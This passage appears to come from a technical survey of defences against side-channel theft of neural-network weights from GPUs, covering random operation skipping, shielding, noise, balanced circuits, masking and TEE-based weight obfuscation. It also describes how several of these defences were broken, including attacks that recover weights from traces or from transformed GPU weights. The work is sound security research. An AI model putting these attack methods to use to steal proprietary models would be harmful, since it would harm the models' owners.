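Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of equal length, or dividing the GPU into separate parts with Multi-Instance GPU, a feature Nvidia offers on its server GPUs. A camera manufacturer can take the easier option of refusing to run other people's programs. Someone with a probe can still see how long each layer takes, and the usual attacker already knows the architecture.

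### Skipping operations at random

Skipping work normally creates a leak, but skipping randomly chosen work can be a countermeasure. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) proposed ignoring some pixels of the input image at each inference and skipping the multiplications that use them. Unlike encryption programs, image classifiers can usually tolerate the missing input and still recognise the picture.

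The method protects only the first layer, on the grounds that attackers need its outputs before they can attack the second. If the device keeps each pixel with probability p = 0.5, half of the traces contain no multiplication with a given weight. In the other half, the timing of the multiplication depends on how many pixels the device skipped before it, and the partial sum lacks the products of those pixels.

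An attacker who looks at a single moment and assumes one particular pattern of skipped pixels is right in only a small share of the traces. For the weight at position j, that share is at most

p · max(p, 1 − p)^(j−1)

As with shuffling, the number of traces an attacker needs rises by the inverse square of this share. At p = 0.5, the factor is 4 for the first weight, 16 for the second and 1,024 for the fifth. Ding and colleagues considered a weight safe once the factor passed 1,000. Measurements on a 168 MHz Cortex-M4, with 100,000 traces each, closely matched the formula.

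Ignoring half the pixels reduces accuracy, so the researchers also trained a map of the most important pixels, which the device never skips. These tend to be near the centre of the image. The table gives the results for the image classifier MobileNetV2, with accuracy losses measured against the 93.15 per cent of small colour photographs it classified correctly without the countermeasure.

| Pixels kept | First weight with a factor above 1,000 (no map) | Accuracy loss, all pixels at risk | Accuracy loss, 40% of pixels never skipped |
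|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 5.35% | 2.23% |
| 60% | 7th | 4.30% | 1.81% |
| 70% | 10th | 3.48% | 1.72% |
| 80% | 16th | 2.13% | 1.05% |

Ding and colleagues recommend keeping 70 per cent of the pixels and never skipping the most important 40 per cent, so each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of being skipped. This added between 0.58 and 2.23 per cent to the running time of three networks, compared with the 18 per cent they give for shuffling and 127 per cent for masking. By their cycle counts, the checks make the first layer take almost three times as long, but the total overhead is low because that layer is a small part of the network.

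The exponential growth also depends on the attacker using ordinary images. If the attacker sets all pixels but one to zero, the other pixels add nothing to the sum, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of them the device skipped. The finished sum then contains the product of interest in at least half the traces. By the same inverse-square rule, the attack would take only about four times as long.

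### How the branches revealed the skipped operations

Before each multiplication, the published defence checks whether the pixel is important and, if it isn't, uses a random bit to decide whether to skip it. The code branches on the result of each check, which breaks the first rule of constant-time programming. In January 2026 *Double Strike* showed that these branches were enough to defeat the defence.

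Ding and colleagues hadn't released their code, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description. They ran it on a Cortex-M4 at 7.37 MHz, using a small network with five neurons in its first layer. Important pixels, skipped pixels and unimportant pixels that the processor still used each produced a pattern of a different length and shape in the power trace, so the researchers could tell which operations had taken place. They kept the segments for important pixels, aligned them and ran an ordinary correlation attack.

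They targeted seven weights in each neuron, of which five were important and two were not, and used up to 50,000 traces:

| | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attack on the protected network | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Attack after sorting the operations | 24 of 25 (96%) |

The one weight they missed also could not be recovered from the unprotected network, so the countermeasure probably wasn't what protected it. The test was a little easier than a real theft would be, because the researchers assumed that all earlier weights in a neuron were already known. They also left out each neuron's first weight, which is hard to distinguish from its doubles and halves.

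The attack also recovered all ten unimportant weights, which the researchers hadn't expected. On this processor, a weight can leak during the multiplication after its own. Each of the ten came just before an important weight, so its signal was still present after the sorting. Each additional unimportant weight in between doubles the number of traces needed.

### Would a version without branches be safe?

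*Double Strike* argues that removing the branches, an obvious fix, wouldn't help. The paper supports this claim only with pseudocode, although it reports experiments for the attack itself.

The proposed repair calculates the address of one of two functions and then calls it. One function multiplies and adds, and the other returns the old sum unchanged. An attacker can no longer see directly whether a pixel is important. But the two functions still look different in a trace, so the attacker can see which pixels the device skipped. A pixel that the device never skips in many inferences is almost certainly important. If the device has an even chance of skipping an unimportant pixel in each inference, the chance that it never skips that pixel in 20 inferences is about one in a million.

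The argument is convincing for that version, but the version isn't constant-time. It has no "if" statement, yet the processor still executes different instructions depending on secret information. A stricter program would set ignored pixels to zero and multiply them anyway, so every pixel would take the same instructions and the same time. An attacker might still recognise an ignored pixel, because adding zero flips no bits in the register, but that would be much harder to see in a single trace than a missing multiplication. *Double Strike* concludes that pruning itself is the root of the weakness, but its experiments don't establish this for a program that always multiplies.

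The stricter program would lose much of the original benefit, though, because it saves no time and no longer shifts later operations. Each weight therefore appears at the same moment in every trace. Important pixels are always present, and an attacker could set the unimportant ones to zero.

The stricter version is also the natural one on a GPU. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies dozens of pixels at once, and a kernel could skip it only if the random choice removed all of them. Developers would more likely set random pixels to zero before the image reaches TensorRT, which they can do without changing Nvidia's kernels. For the *Kraken* layer, a factor of four would raise the number of traces needed for the attack from 300,000 to 1.2 million, which an attacker can record in less than half a day.

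### Loading the bias first

Horvath and colleagues propose a different change to the code in *BarraCUDA*. A convolution kernel normally sets the register for the partial sum to zero, adds the products one by one and adds the bias at the end. If it loaded the bias into the register at the start, the first partial sum would be

s₁ = b + w₁x₁

The attacker knows the input x₁ but has to guess the bias b and the weight w₁ together. In FP16, b and w₁ have 16 bits each, so there are 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Changing when the kernel adds the bias takes practically no extra computation, since it has to add the bias anyway.

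If the attacker considers only values between −5 and 5 for both numbers, about 1.25 billion combinations remain. The original attack tested about 35,000 candidates in six minutes. At that speed, one graphics card would need about 147 days to test every combination, which would cost around $460 at the 13 cents an hour implied by the researchers' 2024 estimate. The attacker also needs about twice as many traces to rule out chance matches.

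The attacker has to do this extra work only once for each filter. After finding the first pair, the attacker knows the partial sum and can recover the remaining weights one at a time, as before. A filter with nine weights takes much longer to attack, but the extra work per weight is small for a filter with several hundred.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues treat large search spaces as much less of an obstacle. They consider even 2⁴⁴ combinations per weight feasible for a well-equipped attacker who needs only a few weights. The bias and first weight together have 2³² combinations, which is 4,096 times smaller, and the attacker would search them once per filter rather than once per weight. An attacker capable of the larger search could therefore easily do the smaller one for each filter.

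The *Kraken* estimate looks optimistic at the speed of the older attack. Searching 2⁴⁴ combinations would take one card about 5,700 years and cost about $6.5 million for a single weight. But computing time also depends on the number of traces. Using 10,000 traces instead of 20 million would cut the data by a factor of 2,000, which could reduce the cost to around $3,200 per weight and shorten the search for a bias and first weight from 147 days to less than two hours. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 10,000-trace result in *Kraken* was for one INT8 weight, not for FP16.

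An attacker may also be able to avoid the joint search if rounding removes the bias. FP16 numbers between 128 and 256 are 0.125 apart, so if a network accepts pixel values up to 255 and the first product is 160, adding a bias of 0.02 usually still gives 160. The attacker can then guess the weight alone. Networks that first scale their pixels to between 0 and 1 don't have this problem.

The idea also requires a bias. The convolutional layers of EfficientNetB0 have none, so Horvath and colleagues added biases to the first layer for their experiment. A developer could instead load a secret constant and subtract it at the end. A fixed constant would delay an attacker only once, so it would have to change at every inference, and the kernel would then need random numbers, as masking does.

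For INT8 networks, the proposal doesn't work with TensorRT's current kernels. They store the partial sum as an integer and the bias as an FP32 number, so they can add the bias only after converting the finished sum. New kernels could load the bias first if it were rounded to a 32-bit integer on the same scale as the sum. The attacker would then have to guess up to 40 bits together, although most biases are small enough to leave far fewer likely values.

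## Shielding, noise and balanced circuits

Changing a kernel's code alters what the GPU computes and when, but each bit flip still draws current. Physical countermeasures act on that current and the electromagnetic field around it. A shield or voltage regulator weakens the signal, a noise generator obscures it, and a balanced circuit makes it nearly the same for all data.

Shielding, added noise and balanced circuits are all meant to lower the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of the part of the signal an attacker can predict divided by the variance of everything else.

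### Why noise alone buys little time

In terms of the SNR, the formula of Brier and colleagues for the correct guess's correlation becomes

ρ = 1/√(1 + 1/SNR)

When the SNR is far below 1, this is close to √SNR. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026), in *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the number of traces needed to distinguish a correlation from zero:

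N = 3 + 8 · (z / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)))²

Here z sets the confidence level and is about 3.72 for 99.99 per cent. For small correlations the logarithm is close to 2ρ, so N is about 2z²/ρ². A correlation of 0.01 takes about 277,000 traces, and 0.005 takes about 1.1 million. Real attacks need more because they must also distinguish the correct weight from similar ones, but the number still scales with 1/ρ².

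An attacker therefore needs only four times as many traces when noise halves the correlation, but the defender has to quadruple the total noise variance to halve it. The table shows this calculation for the two Jetson attacks.

| Total noise variance | Correlation | FP16 attack, Jetson Nano | INT8 attack, Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | Unchanged | 20 million traces, 10 days | 300,000 traces, 2.4 hours |
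| 4× | One half | 80 million traces, 40 days | 1.2 million traces, 10 hours |
| 100× | One tenth | 2 billion traces, 2.7 years | 30 million traces, 10 days |

Producing the extra noise is difficult because the measurements are already so noisy. On the Jetson Nano, the noise has about 10,000 times the variance of the part the attacker predicts, which comes from a single 16-bit value. A noise generator made of 16-bit registers that fill with random bits would need about 10,000 of them to switch in every clock cycle just to double the number of traces the attacker needs. A better probe position would reduce the existing noise and make the generator more effective, but the attack would already need fewer traces without the generator.

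Horvath and colleagues list added noise among the possible countermeasures in *BarraCUDA*, without testing it.

### Shields and heat sinks

A shield has a different limitation, which is that it weakens the chip's own noise along with the signal. Suppose it reduces the strength of the field by a factor of k. The variance of the predictable signal, S, and that of the chip's other activity, C, both fall by k². The noise of the probe, amplifier and oscilloscope, M, stays the same. The ratio becomes

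SNR = S / (C + k²M)

If M is 1 per cent of C, a shield that weakens the field tenfold only doubles the number of traces the attacker needs, while one that weakens it a hundredfold multiplies that number by 100. A shield works best when the signal is already close to the receiver's noise, as it is at a distance.

This fits with *Kraken*, in which Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without masking or shuffling. They tested only glass, apparently the side panel of the computer's case. A metal panel should block far more, but the GPU's 2,565 MHz signal has a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, so long gaps between panels could still let it out.

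They are less optimistic about shielding when an attacker has the device on a bench and can remove the shield. A shield also does not stop an attacker from measuring the current in the supply lines.

Heat sinks and packaging have delayed attackers only slightly. The researchers removed the heat sinks from both Jetson modules and cooled the chips with an external fan. This exposed the Orin Nano's silicon, but some other packages would require chemical etching. On a desktop card such as the RTX 4090, removing the heat sink without suitable cooling equipment could damage the GPU or make it shut down. No one recorded traces from a Jetson with its heat sink in place, so the heat sink's effect on the number of traces an attack needs is unknown.

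### Detecting an intruder

A device with tamper detection reacts when someone opens it. Payment terminals, for example, can surround their circuits with a mesh of fine wires and erase the secret keys if a wire breaks. A camera could encrypt its stored network and erase the decryption key in the same way. The attacker needs a working device for hours or days of recording, so erasing the key would end the attack.

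An enclosure with a tamper-sensing mesh could help even if the GPU leaks badly, but its sensors need a battery to work when the device is unplugged, and it must let out the GPU's heat. An attacker can also buy several devices and practise getting past the mesh. Mohammadi and colleagues describe many edge devices as having minimal tamper resistance and cost-sensitive designs. None of the Jetson experiments involved tamper sensors, so they don't measure how much delay such sensors would cause.

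### Voltage regulators and unsteady clocks

An on-chip voltage regulator smooths fast changes in the current that the chip draws from the board, which could weaken the signal at the capacitors beside a Jetson chip. The circuits that the regulator powers would switch as before, so a probe directly above the registers could bypass much of the protection.

Most measurements come from encryption chips. Some regulator designs have withstood correlation attacks with up to 10 million traces. Engineers have also protected an AES circuit by making the clock signal rise and fall more slowly and randomising its timing. This raised the number of traces an attack needed by a factor of 1,800. It increased area by 11 per cent and power by less than 3 per cent, and reduced performance by less than 6 per cent. An AES circuit is tiny compared with a GPU, and slower clock edges would be harder to tolerate in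 a chip that runs near its maximum speed.

Ordinary changes in clock frequency are not enough to prevent leakage. In *Kraken*, the RTX 4090 raised its reported clock from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz when it processed 128 inputs at once. A receiver tuned to 2,565 MHz still detected a weight-dependent signal, while the signal at 2,865 MHz was negligible.

### What Nvidia promises

Nvidia acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised preventing physical access, but a company that sells cameras or drones to the public can't easily do that.

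Nvidia's documented security features for Jetson modules include disk encryption, secure key storage and protection against reinstalling old software, which protect data at rest and the integrity of the software. Memory encryption is the most relevant to side-channel leakage. According to Nvidia's *Memory Encryption*, the Jetson Orin and Thor can encrypt data with AES before writing it to certain reserved regions of memory, to stop attackers from reading it off the hardware. The memory system decrypts the data before returning it to the unit that requested it, so the GPU computes with the same weights, and its registers flip the same bits, whether or not the memory is encrypted.

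Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offer a broader feature called confidential computing, which isolates a customer's program from the cloud operator. In a post on the H100 GPU, Nvidia lists side-channel and physical attacks among the remaining risks of ordinary virtual machines and presents confidential computing as a solution. Nvidia's promotional page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes customers who keep model weights "encrypted throughout active inference".

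That can't be literally true inside the arithmetic units, which can't multiply AES-encrypted numbers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes on the design, explains that everything in the GPU's protected memory is unencrypted because the cores have to use it. The notes list opening the package and probing its memory as outside the threat model. Nvidia's whitepaper on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs discusses side-channel attacks that use performance counters, which the GPU disables in confidential mode. This stops other software from using the counters to spy on a program, but it doesn't protect against a physical probe.

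It is also unclear whether Jetson users can turn the feature on. In the forum post *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, a developer who believed the hardware supported it said they had found no specific instructions in the standard Jetson software.

### Circuits that switch equally for all data

Dual-rail logic represents each bit with a pair of wires. The first wire goes to 1 if the bit is 1, and the second if the bit is 0. The precharge version also resets both wires to 0 before each calculation. An ordinary 8-bit register that starts at zero flips two bits to store 3 and three bits to store 7. In the precharged dual-rail version, eight of the 16 wires rise for either number.

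Dual-rail circuits switch more often than ordinary ones. An ordinary wire carrying random bits changes in half of all clock cycles on average. A dual-rail pair makes two changes every cycle, because one wire always rises and then falls again when the pair resets. That is four times as many changes, before counting the extra gates. If the reset takes up half of each clock cycle, the circuit also has less time to calculate.

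Equal numbers of changes don't guarantee equal currents. In a common version called WDDL, an AND gate drives one wire of a pair and an OR gate drives the other, and the two gates have different internal capacitances. *A VLSI Design Flow for Secure Side-Channel Attack Resistant ICs* (2007) states that balancing the logic reduces leakage but can't eliminate it unless designers also balance the transistors. The wires in a pair would also have to be identical, which is impossible in practice.

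*Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) reports an attack on an AES chip built in WDDL. The attack recovered 11 of the 16 key bytes after an average of 255,000 traces each, but the other five remained secret after 1.5 million. A similar result for a neural network would mean that an attacker could recover most of the weights but would find the rest harder to recover. The sign bit that Dubey and colleagues protected with WDDL in *MaskedNet* leaked much sooner, after 40,000 traces.

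Designers can cancel some of the imbalance by placing a second copy of the circuit on the chip, with the two wires of each pair swapped. *Evaluating the Duplication of Dual-Rail Precharge Logics on FPGAs* describes an earlier design in which this drastically reduced leakage but doubled the resources used again. Duplication is better suited to protecting against an attacker who measures the whole chip's power than one who uses a small probe, which could pick up one copy more strongly than the other because they are in different places.

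*Dual-Rail Precharge Logic-Based Side-Channel Countermeasure for DNN Systolic Array* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies dual-rail precharge logic to systolic arrays, the kind of accelerator that Li and colleagues attacked. *Double Strike* also cites work on "frequency-aware" countermeasures for systolic arrays, which take clock frequency into account in the choice of protection. Frequency affects the signal because at high speeds the current from one cycle overlaps with the current from the next, so each point in a trace mixes more operations.

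### A counter that never stands still

A designer who knows exactly which part of an accelerator leaks can balance that part alone. Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Make it Darker* for a binarised network that computes inside its memory. Multiplying two one-bit numbers gives a 0 or a 1, and a counter adds up the ones. An ordinary counter reveals the data because it changes only when it receives a 1, and because the number of bits that flip depends on the count. Moving from 3 (011) to 4 (100), for example, flips three bits.

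The new counter uses a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by exactly one bit. When it receives a 0, it alternates between counting up and counting down, so one bit flips every time. These steps cancel out, apart from a possible surplus of one that the circuit subtracts at the end. A second circuit shuffles each group of eight products.

On an FPGA at 25 MHz, a correlation attack succeeded with 4,500 traces on the original circuit and failed with 1 million on the protected one. The t-value also stayed below 4.5. Mir and colleagues compared the overhead with that of masking the same circuit:

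| Overhead in a 40-nanometre chip design | Balanced counter and shuffling | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 37% | 470% |
| Power | 51.2% | 683% |
| Clock cycles | 0% | 3% |

These percentages cover the small counting circuit, not the memory array, so the overhead for a whole chip would be lower.

Tested separately, the counter had a more modest effect, lowering the average SNR from 6.6 to −1.8 decibels, a factor of about seven. If the number of traces an attack needs is inversely proportional to the SNR, as it is when the SNR is small, the counter would increase that number at most sevenfold. The shuffling must therefore account for much of the measured resistance. By the paper's calculation, the probability of the same order occurring twice is only (1/8)¹⁶, but as with BlackJack, an attacker doesn't need the whole order to repeat, because each product has only eight possible places in its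 group and the total after each group is the same in any order.

*Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* also found that balancing a counter and duplicating its circuit worked better than traditional dual-rail logic. Neither method transfers easily to a GPU, because a one-bit product changes the count by at most 1, while an INT8 product can change a partial sum by thousands and flip many bits.

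### The six per cent countermeasure

Rajabzadeh and Jahanian report an even lower overhead for their masking method, which uses about 6 per cent more area to make an attack "eight times more challenging". This overhead is closer to that of the most lightweight hiding techniques.

One attack on LeNet, a small image classifier running on an FPGA, used no probe. A sensor circuit on the same chip measured how the network's activity changed the supply voltage and thus the speed of nearby gates. With 20,000 traces, the attack recovered a 16-bit weight. A shield or tamper mesh would not have stopped it, and a customer sharing a cloud FPGA could carry it out remotely.

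The researchers tried three versions of the countermeasure:

| Version | Extra lookup tables | Correlation in the attack | Minimum traces by their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | none | 0.049 | not given |
| XOR with random numbers | 5% | 0.021 | 65,506 |
| Masked adder | 6% | 0.038 | 19,152 |
| Masked multiplier | 8% | 0.032 | 22,906 |

Attacks on all three failed with 160,000 traces, eight times the 20,000 that had been enough before. The factor is eight because testing stopped at 160,000 traces. The formula gives much weaker assurance. For the masked adder, it guarantees resistance to fewer traces than the original attack used.

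The correlations are also suspiciously high for a masked circuit. With 160,000 traces, chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.0025. If the values in the table belong to the correct weight and come from the full set of traces, all three versions still have first-order leakage.

The designs may explain this. The first version XORs the input and the weight with the same random number, multiplies the results and corrects the product with a second number. With an input of 5, a weight of 7 and a random number of 3, the circuit computes 6 × 4 = 24 and must XOR it with 59 to get 35. The obvious way to find 59 is to compute 35 first, which would leak the true product. The other versions use gates that split their output into two shares but take unmasked inputs, which helps explain why they are so much smaller than the FPGA designs that mask an entire network. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian left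 t-tests and second-order attacks to future work.

### What a GPU maker would have to change

A software update can change the instructions a GPU runs but not its wires, gates or regulators. Companies that build products around a finished GPU can only add protections around it, such as a shield, a sealed enclosure or tamper sensors.

Nvidia could start by balancing the registers that hold partial sums, since the published attacks target them. That would leave the sums inside the Tensor Cores unprotected, and Horvath and colleagues consider those a possible target too. Protecting both would require balancing the multipliers, adders and registers, as well as the buffers and wires between them. With four times the switching activity, an edge GPU already running at its power limit would have to slow down considerably. A more limited option would be to build one multiprocessor from balanced circuits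 and run only the secret layers on it, though the other multiprocessors would then sit idle or work on public layers.

Customers would also need a way to check the result. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered sources to reconstruct how Nvidia's existing protection works, because only the driver's kernel module is open source. The details matter even more for balanced circuits, since a small difference in capacitance between two wires can bring the leak back. Nvidia would have to publish leakage tests for each chip, including tests with a local probe and with varying weights, or give independent laboratories enough access to run them.

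## Computing on transformed weights beside a trusted processor

A company that builds products around a finished GPU can't rebalance the chip's circuits, but it can keep the true weights off the GPU. Many processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone. A TEE is an isolated area whose code and data the rest of the device, including the operating system, can't read. The TEE stores a secret transformation, the GPU does the heavy arithmetic on transformed weights, and the TEE converts the results back.

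Running the whole network inside the TEE would be simpler, but TEEs are small and slow. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was tested on a HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor, which had 14 MB for trusted programs. AlexNet, one of the image classifiers tested, takes up 242 MB. In MobileNet, another of the classifiers, the linear layers (those that only multiply and add) account for about 99 per cent of the running time, so these are the layers worth sending to a GPU. *Slalom* (2018) had already sent linear layers to a GPU, using SGX as the TEE. It processed 4 to 11 times as many inputs per second as SGX alone and hid the user's data from the GPU. It left the weights readable, so later systems transformed them before sending them to the GPU.

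### How a layer survives the transformation

Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron has weights 2 and 3, and the second has weights 1 and 4. The TEE multiplies the first neuron's weights by 2 and the second's by 3, then swaps the neurons. For inputs of 5 and 1, the calculation runs as follows:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
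| Scaled | 4, 6 | 3, 12 |
| Swapped, as the GPU receives them | 3, 12 | 4, 6 |
| GPU's results | 27 | 26 |
| TEE swaps them back | 26 | 27 |
| TEE divides by 2 and 3 | 13 | 9 |

The true weights give the same results, since 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13 and 1 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 9. The TEE performs one division per neuron and the GPU performs one multiplication per weight, so a layer with 768 inputs and 768 neurons requires 768 divisions on the TEE and 589,824 multiplications on the GPU.

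The TEE usually hides the layer's inputs too. As *From Models to Services* (2026) describes Slalom's method, the TEE adds random numbers R to the inputs X, and later subtracts the effect of R on the result:

(X + R)W − RW = XW

This works only for linear steps. Suppose a neuron's true sum is −4 and the random numbers add 6, so the GPU's result is 2. ReLU should turn −4 into 0, but on the GPU it would leave the 2 unchanged, and subtracting 6 would give −4. The TEE therefore has to remove the random part before it applies the activation function. (ReLU still works after swapping and positive scaling, but many other activation functions don't work after scaling.) So data travel to the TEE and back at nearly every layer. *Amulet* (2025) needs only two exchanges per inference and reports latency at most 4.8 times that of an unprotected GPU.

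### What a probe on the GPU would find

These systems assume an attacker who can read everything outside the TEE, including the GPU's memory, and who can therefore copy the transformed weights directly. A correlation attack on the GPU would at best recover the same numbers, after hours or days of recording.

The GPU's signals depend only on the transformed weights and the inputs the GPU receives, so they can't reveal more than those do. A scheme that resists an attacker who reads them all directly also resists any number of traces from the GPU. Masking on a GPU can't offer this guarantee, because both shares of a weight pass through circuits that might combine them. Here the secret transformation never enters the GPU, so glitches and higher-order attacks don't matter. The security of the GPU's part depends only on whether someone who has the transformed weights can undo the transformation.

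### The measured cost

Wang, Dong and colleagues (*Game of Arrows*, 2025) timed several schemes on a desktop with an SGX processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080. TSQP rescales the weights, ShadowNet also reorders them and adds random filters, and the researchers' own scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a hidden vector to each neuron's weights. ViT-Base is an image classifier, and GPT2-XL is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

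| Inference time (milliseconds) | ViT-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 4,382 |
| Slalom (weights unprotected) | 227 | 4,341 |

The transformation adds between 1 and 50 per cent to Slalom's running time, but most of the delay comes from using the TEE. With ArrowCloak, the GPU's calculations took only 16 per cent of the total inference time.

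On the HiKey960, an embedded board, ShadowNet also increased inference time, by 61 per cent for AlexNet and 221 per cent for ResNet-44. Across four networks it added between 48 and 284 milliseconds, more than the 33 milliseconds available for each frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second. None of these measurements comes from a Jetson, where the processor and GPU share memory and transfers might take less time.

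### Undoing the transformation with a public model

When a secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, most of its weights have changed only slightly. Suppose the two neurons in the example had weights (2.1, 3) and (1, 3.9) in the public model. The attacker finds (3, 12) in the GPU's first column and (4, 6) in its second. Scaling doesn't change the ratio of a neuron's first weight to its second, which is 0.25 in the first column and 0.67 in the second. In the public model the ratios are 0.70 and 0.26, so the columns must have changed places. Shrinking (4, 6) to the length of (2.1, 3) gives about (2.03, 3.05), close to the true weights of (2, 3).

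Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, does this with vectors of hundreds of weights, then fine-tunes the copy on less than 1 per cent of the original training data. It defeated all five schemes they tested, including ShadowNet and TSQP. Against ShadowNet, the copy of a ViT-Base classifier reached 98.54 per cent accuracy on small photographs. Copying unprotected weights gave 98.84 per cent, and training from the public model without using the weights on the GPU gave 51.92 per cent.

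Hiding only part of the model has the same weakness. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) sorted ten such designs into five groups by whether they protect the first layers, the last layers, random middle layers, the largest weights, or the nonlinear layers with the rest obfuscated. An attacker can replace the protected parts with weights from the public model and retrain. *TEESlice* (2024) addresses this by separating the secrets before training. As *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) describes it, the public model stays unchanged as a backbone, and the developer trains small private "slices" that run in the TEE. A probe on the GPU would then expose only public weights.

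GroupCover (2024) replaces each neuron's weights with a mixture of several neurons' weights, which changes the ratios. Undoing the mixture requires a slow matrix multiplication in the TEE. *TensorShield* (2025), which keeps only the most important weights in the TEE, reports running up to 25 times as fast on the HiKey960 as the systems it was compared with, including GroupCover. GroupCover's secrecy is also uncertain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that GroupCover groups similar neurons together instead of choosing them at random, so the public model may help an attacker guess the groups.

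ArrowCloak was meant to hide the ratios with less overhead. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each neuron's weights, and its designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this argument doesn't hold, and then broke the scheme. Because every neuron's weights contain some of the same vector, a statistical analysis of the whole matrix reveals it. The attacker removes it and matches the remainder to the public model. The attack needed no training data and no queries to the model. It identified at least 99.92 per cent of the neurons, and the copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94 to 99.5 per cent of inputs.

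Using many secret vectors instead of one makes the copy match the original less closely. With 512 vectors on a two-class language task, the copy agreed with the original only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But removing 512 vectors from each result takes the TEE much of the time that the GPU saves.

### ConvShatter

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) presents ConvShatter, a scheme for convolutional networks that splits each filter into parts. Suppose one weight of a filter is 7. The system creates two random shared filters, with weights of 4 and 10 in the same place, and secret coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2. It subtracts 0.5 × 4 and 0.2 × 10 from the 7 and gives the GPU the remaining 3. The GPU applies all three filters to the image, along with decoys whose results the TEE discards. The TEE multiplies the two shared results by their coefficients and adds them to the third,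 which restores the result for a weight of 7. ConvShatter also shuffles the order of the input channels and filters.

Accuracy stayed the same for all 12 combinations of network and image dataset. With ConvShatter, AlexNet processed 5,860 small photographs a second, compared with 4,560 with GroupCover and 7,975 with the baseline. On average, ConvShatter ran at 71 per cent of the baseline's speed and GroupCover at 56 per cent. The baseline already divides the work between a TEE and a GPU, so the slowdown compared with a plain GPU would be larger. The paper doesn't name the hardware, and the claimed 16 per cent saving in its abstract still has a note beside it to add the real figure.

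Its security result is also weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues report that attackers who used the weights from the GPU reached only 0.56 times the accuracy they would have had without them. Attackers can always ignore those weights, so a ratio below 1 means the attack was badly suited to the scheme.

A better attack may exist, because the published algorithm saves time by using the same coefficients for every filter in a layer, and so subtracts the same amount from each. If the first filter has a 7 and another has a 9 in the same position, subtracting 4 from both gives the GPU 3 and 5, which still differ by 2. Masking with one random share per layer has the same flaw. An attacker might use these differences to work out the order of the channels, then estimate the common amount by comparing the layer's average filter with the average in the public model. No one appears to have tried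 this.

### Fixed or renewed transformations

If the transformation is fixed at deployment, every inference uses the same transformed weights, and an attacker can average as many traces as necessary. Changing the transformation at each inference would remove the constant target that a correlation attack relies on, much as fresh shares do in masking.

Renewal takes a lot of computation, however. Rewriting a 768 × 768 matrix means changing 589,824 numbers, which takes about as many operations as multiplying one input vector by the matrix. For a language model that generates one token at a time, the TEE might as well do the whole calculation. Renewal makes more sense for a convolutional filter that the GPU applies at thousands of positions.

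Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, reads the GPU's memory and compares four differently transformed copies of the same weights. This separates the weights from the added masks, because only the weights are common to all four copies. Collapse then uses the public model to restore the order and size of the weights. Averaged over ten tests, the attacker's copies of models protected by ArrowCloak were 90.3 per cent accurate, compared with 91.1 per cent for copies made from unprotected weights and 62.5 per cent for copies made without any weights from the GPU. Collapse was about as successful against the LoRO defence. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had reported 1.49 times the normal latency for this defence, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE.

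Zhou and colleagues propose mixing both the rows and the columns of the matrix. This reduced the accuracy of the Collapse attack to that of an attacker without the GPU's weights, but they didn't adapt the attack to the new scheme and don't claim that the scheme is secure in general.

The random numbers that hide a layer's inputs pose the same dilemma. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) timed the language model Llama 3 8B on a server with SGX and an Nvidia A100. The model took 187 seconds to produce its first token when the TEE used new random numbers each time and had to calculate their effect on every result. It took 3.61 seconds when the TEE instead combined ten stored random vectors, and their stored effects, in random proportions.

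The shortcut is insecure. Suppose the table held a single vector, (1, 2). The TEE would then hide two values a and b as a + t and b + 2t, with a new t each time. Doubling the first and subtracting the second cancels t and leaves 2a − b. With ten vectors, an attacker needs slightly more than ten observations to find combinations that cancel them all. The attacker then feeds in one non-zero value at a time to see where the TEE moves it, which reveals the secret order of the weights.

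In a simulation of the protocol, the attack took about 6.2 minutes and 14,346 queries for one layer. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack needs no public model and recovers the weights exactly. ConvShatter also calculates the effects of its random numbers in advance, so it may have the same weakness.

### Leakage from the TEE

None of these studies tested its system with power or electromagnetic traces. Sun and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE, Saini and colleagues assume there are none, and Zheng and colleagues treat the TEE as perfectly secure and leave protection against timing and power leakage to future work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a TEE is not designed to withstand a physical attacker. It cites TEE.Fail, an attack that intercepts traffic between a processor and its memory and exploits encryption that turns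 identical data into identical ciphertext.

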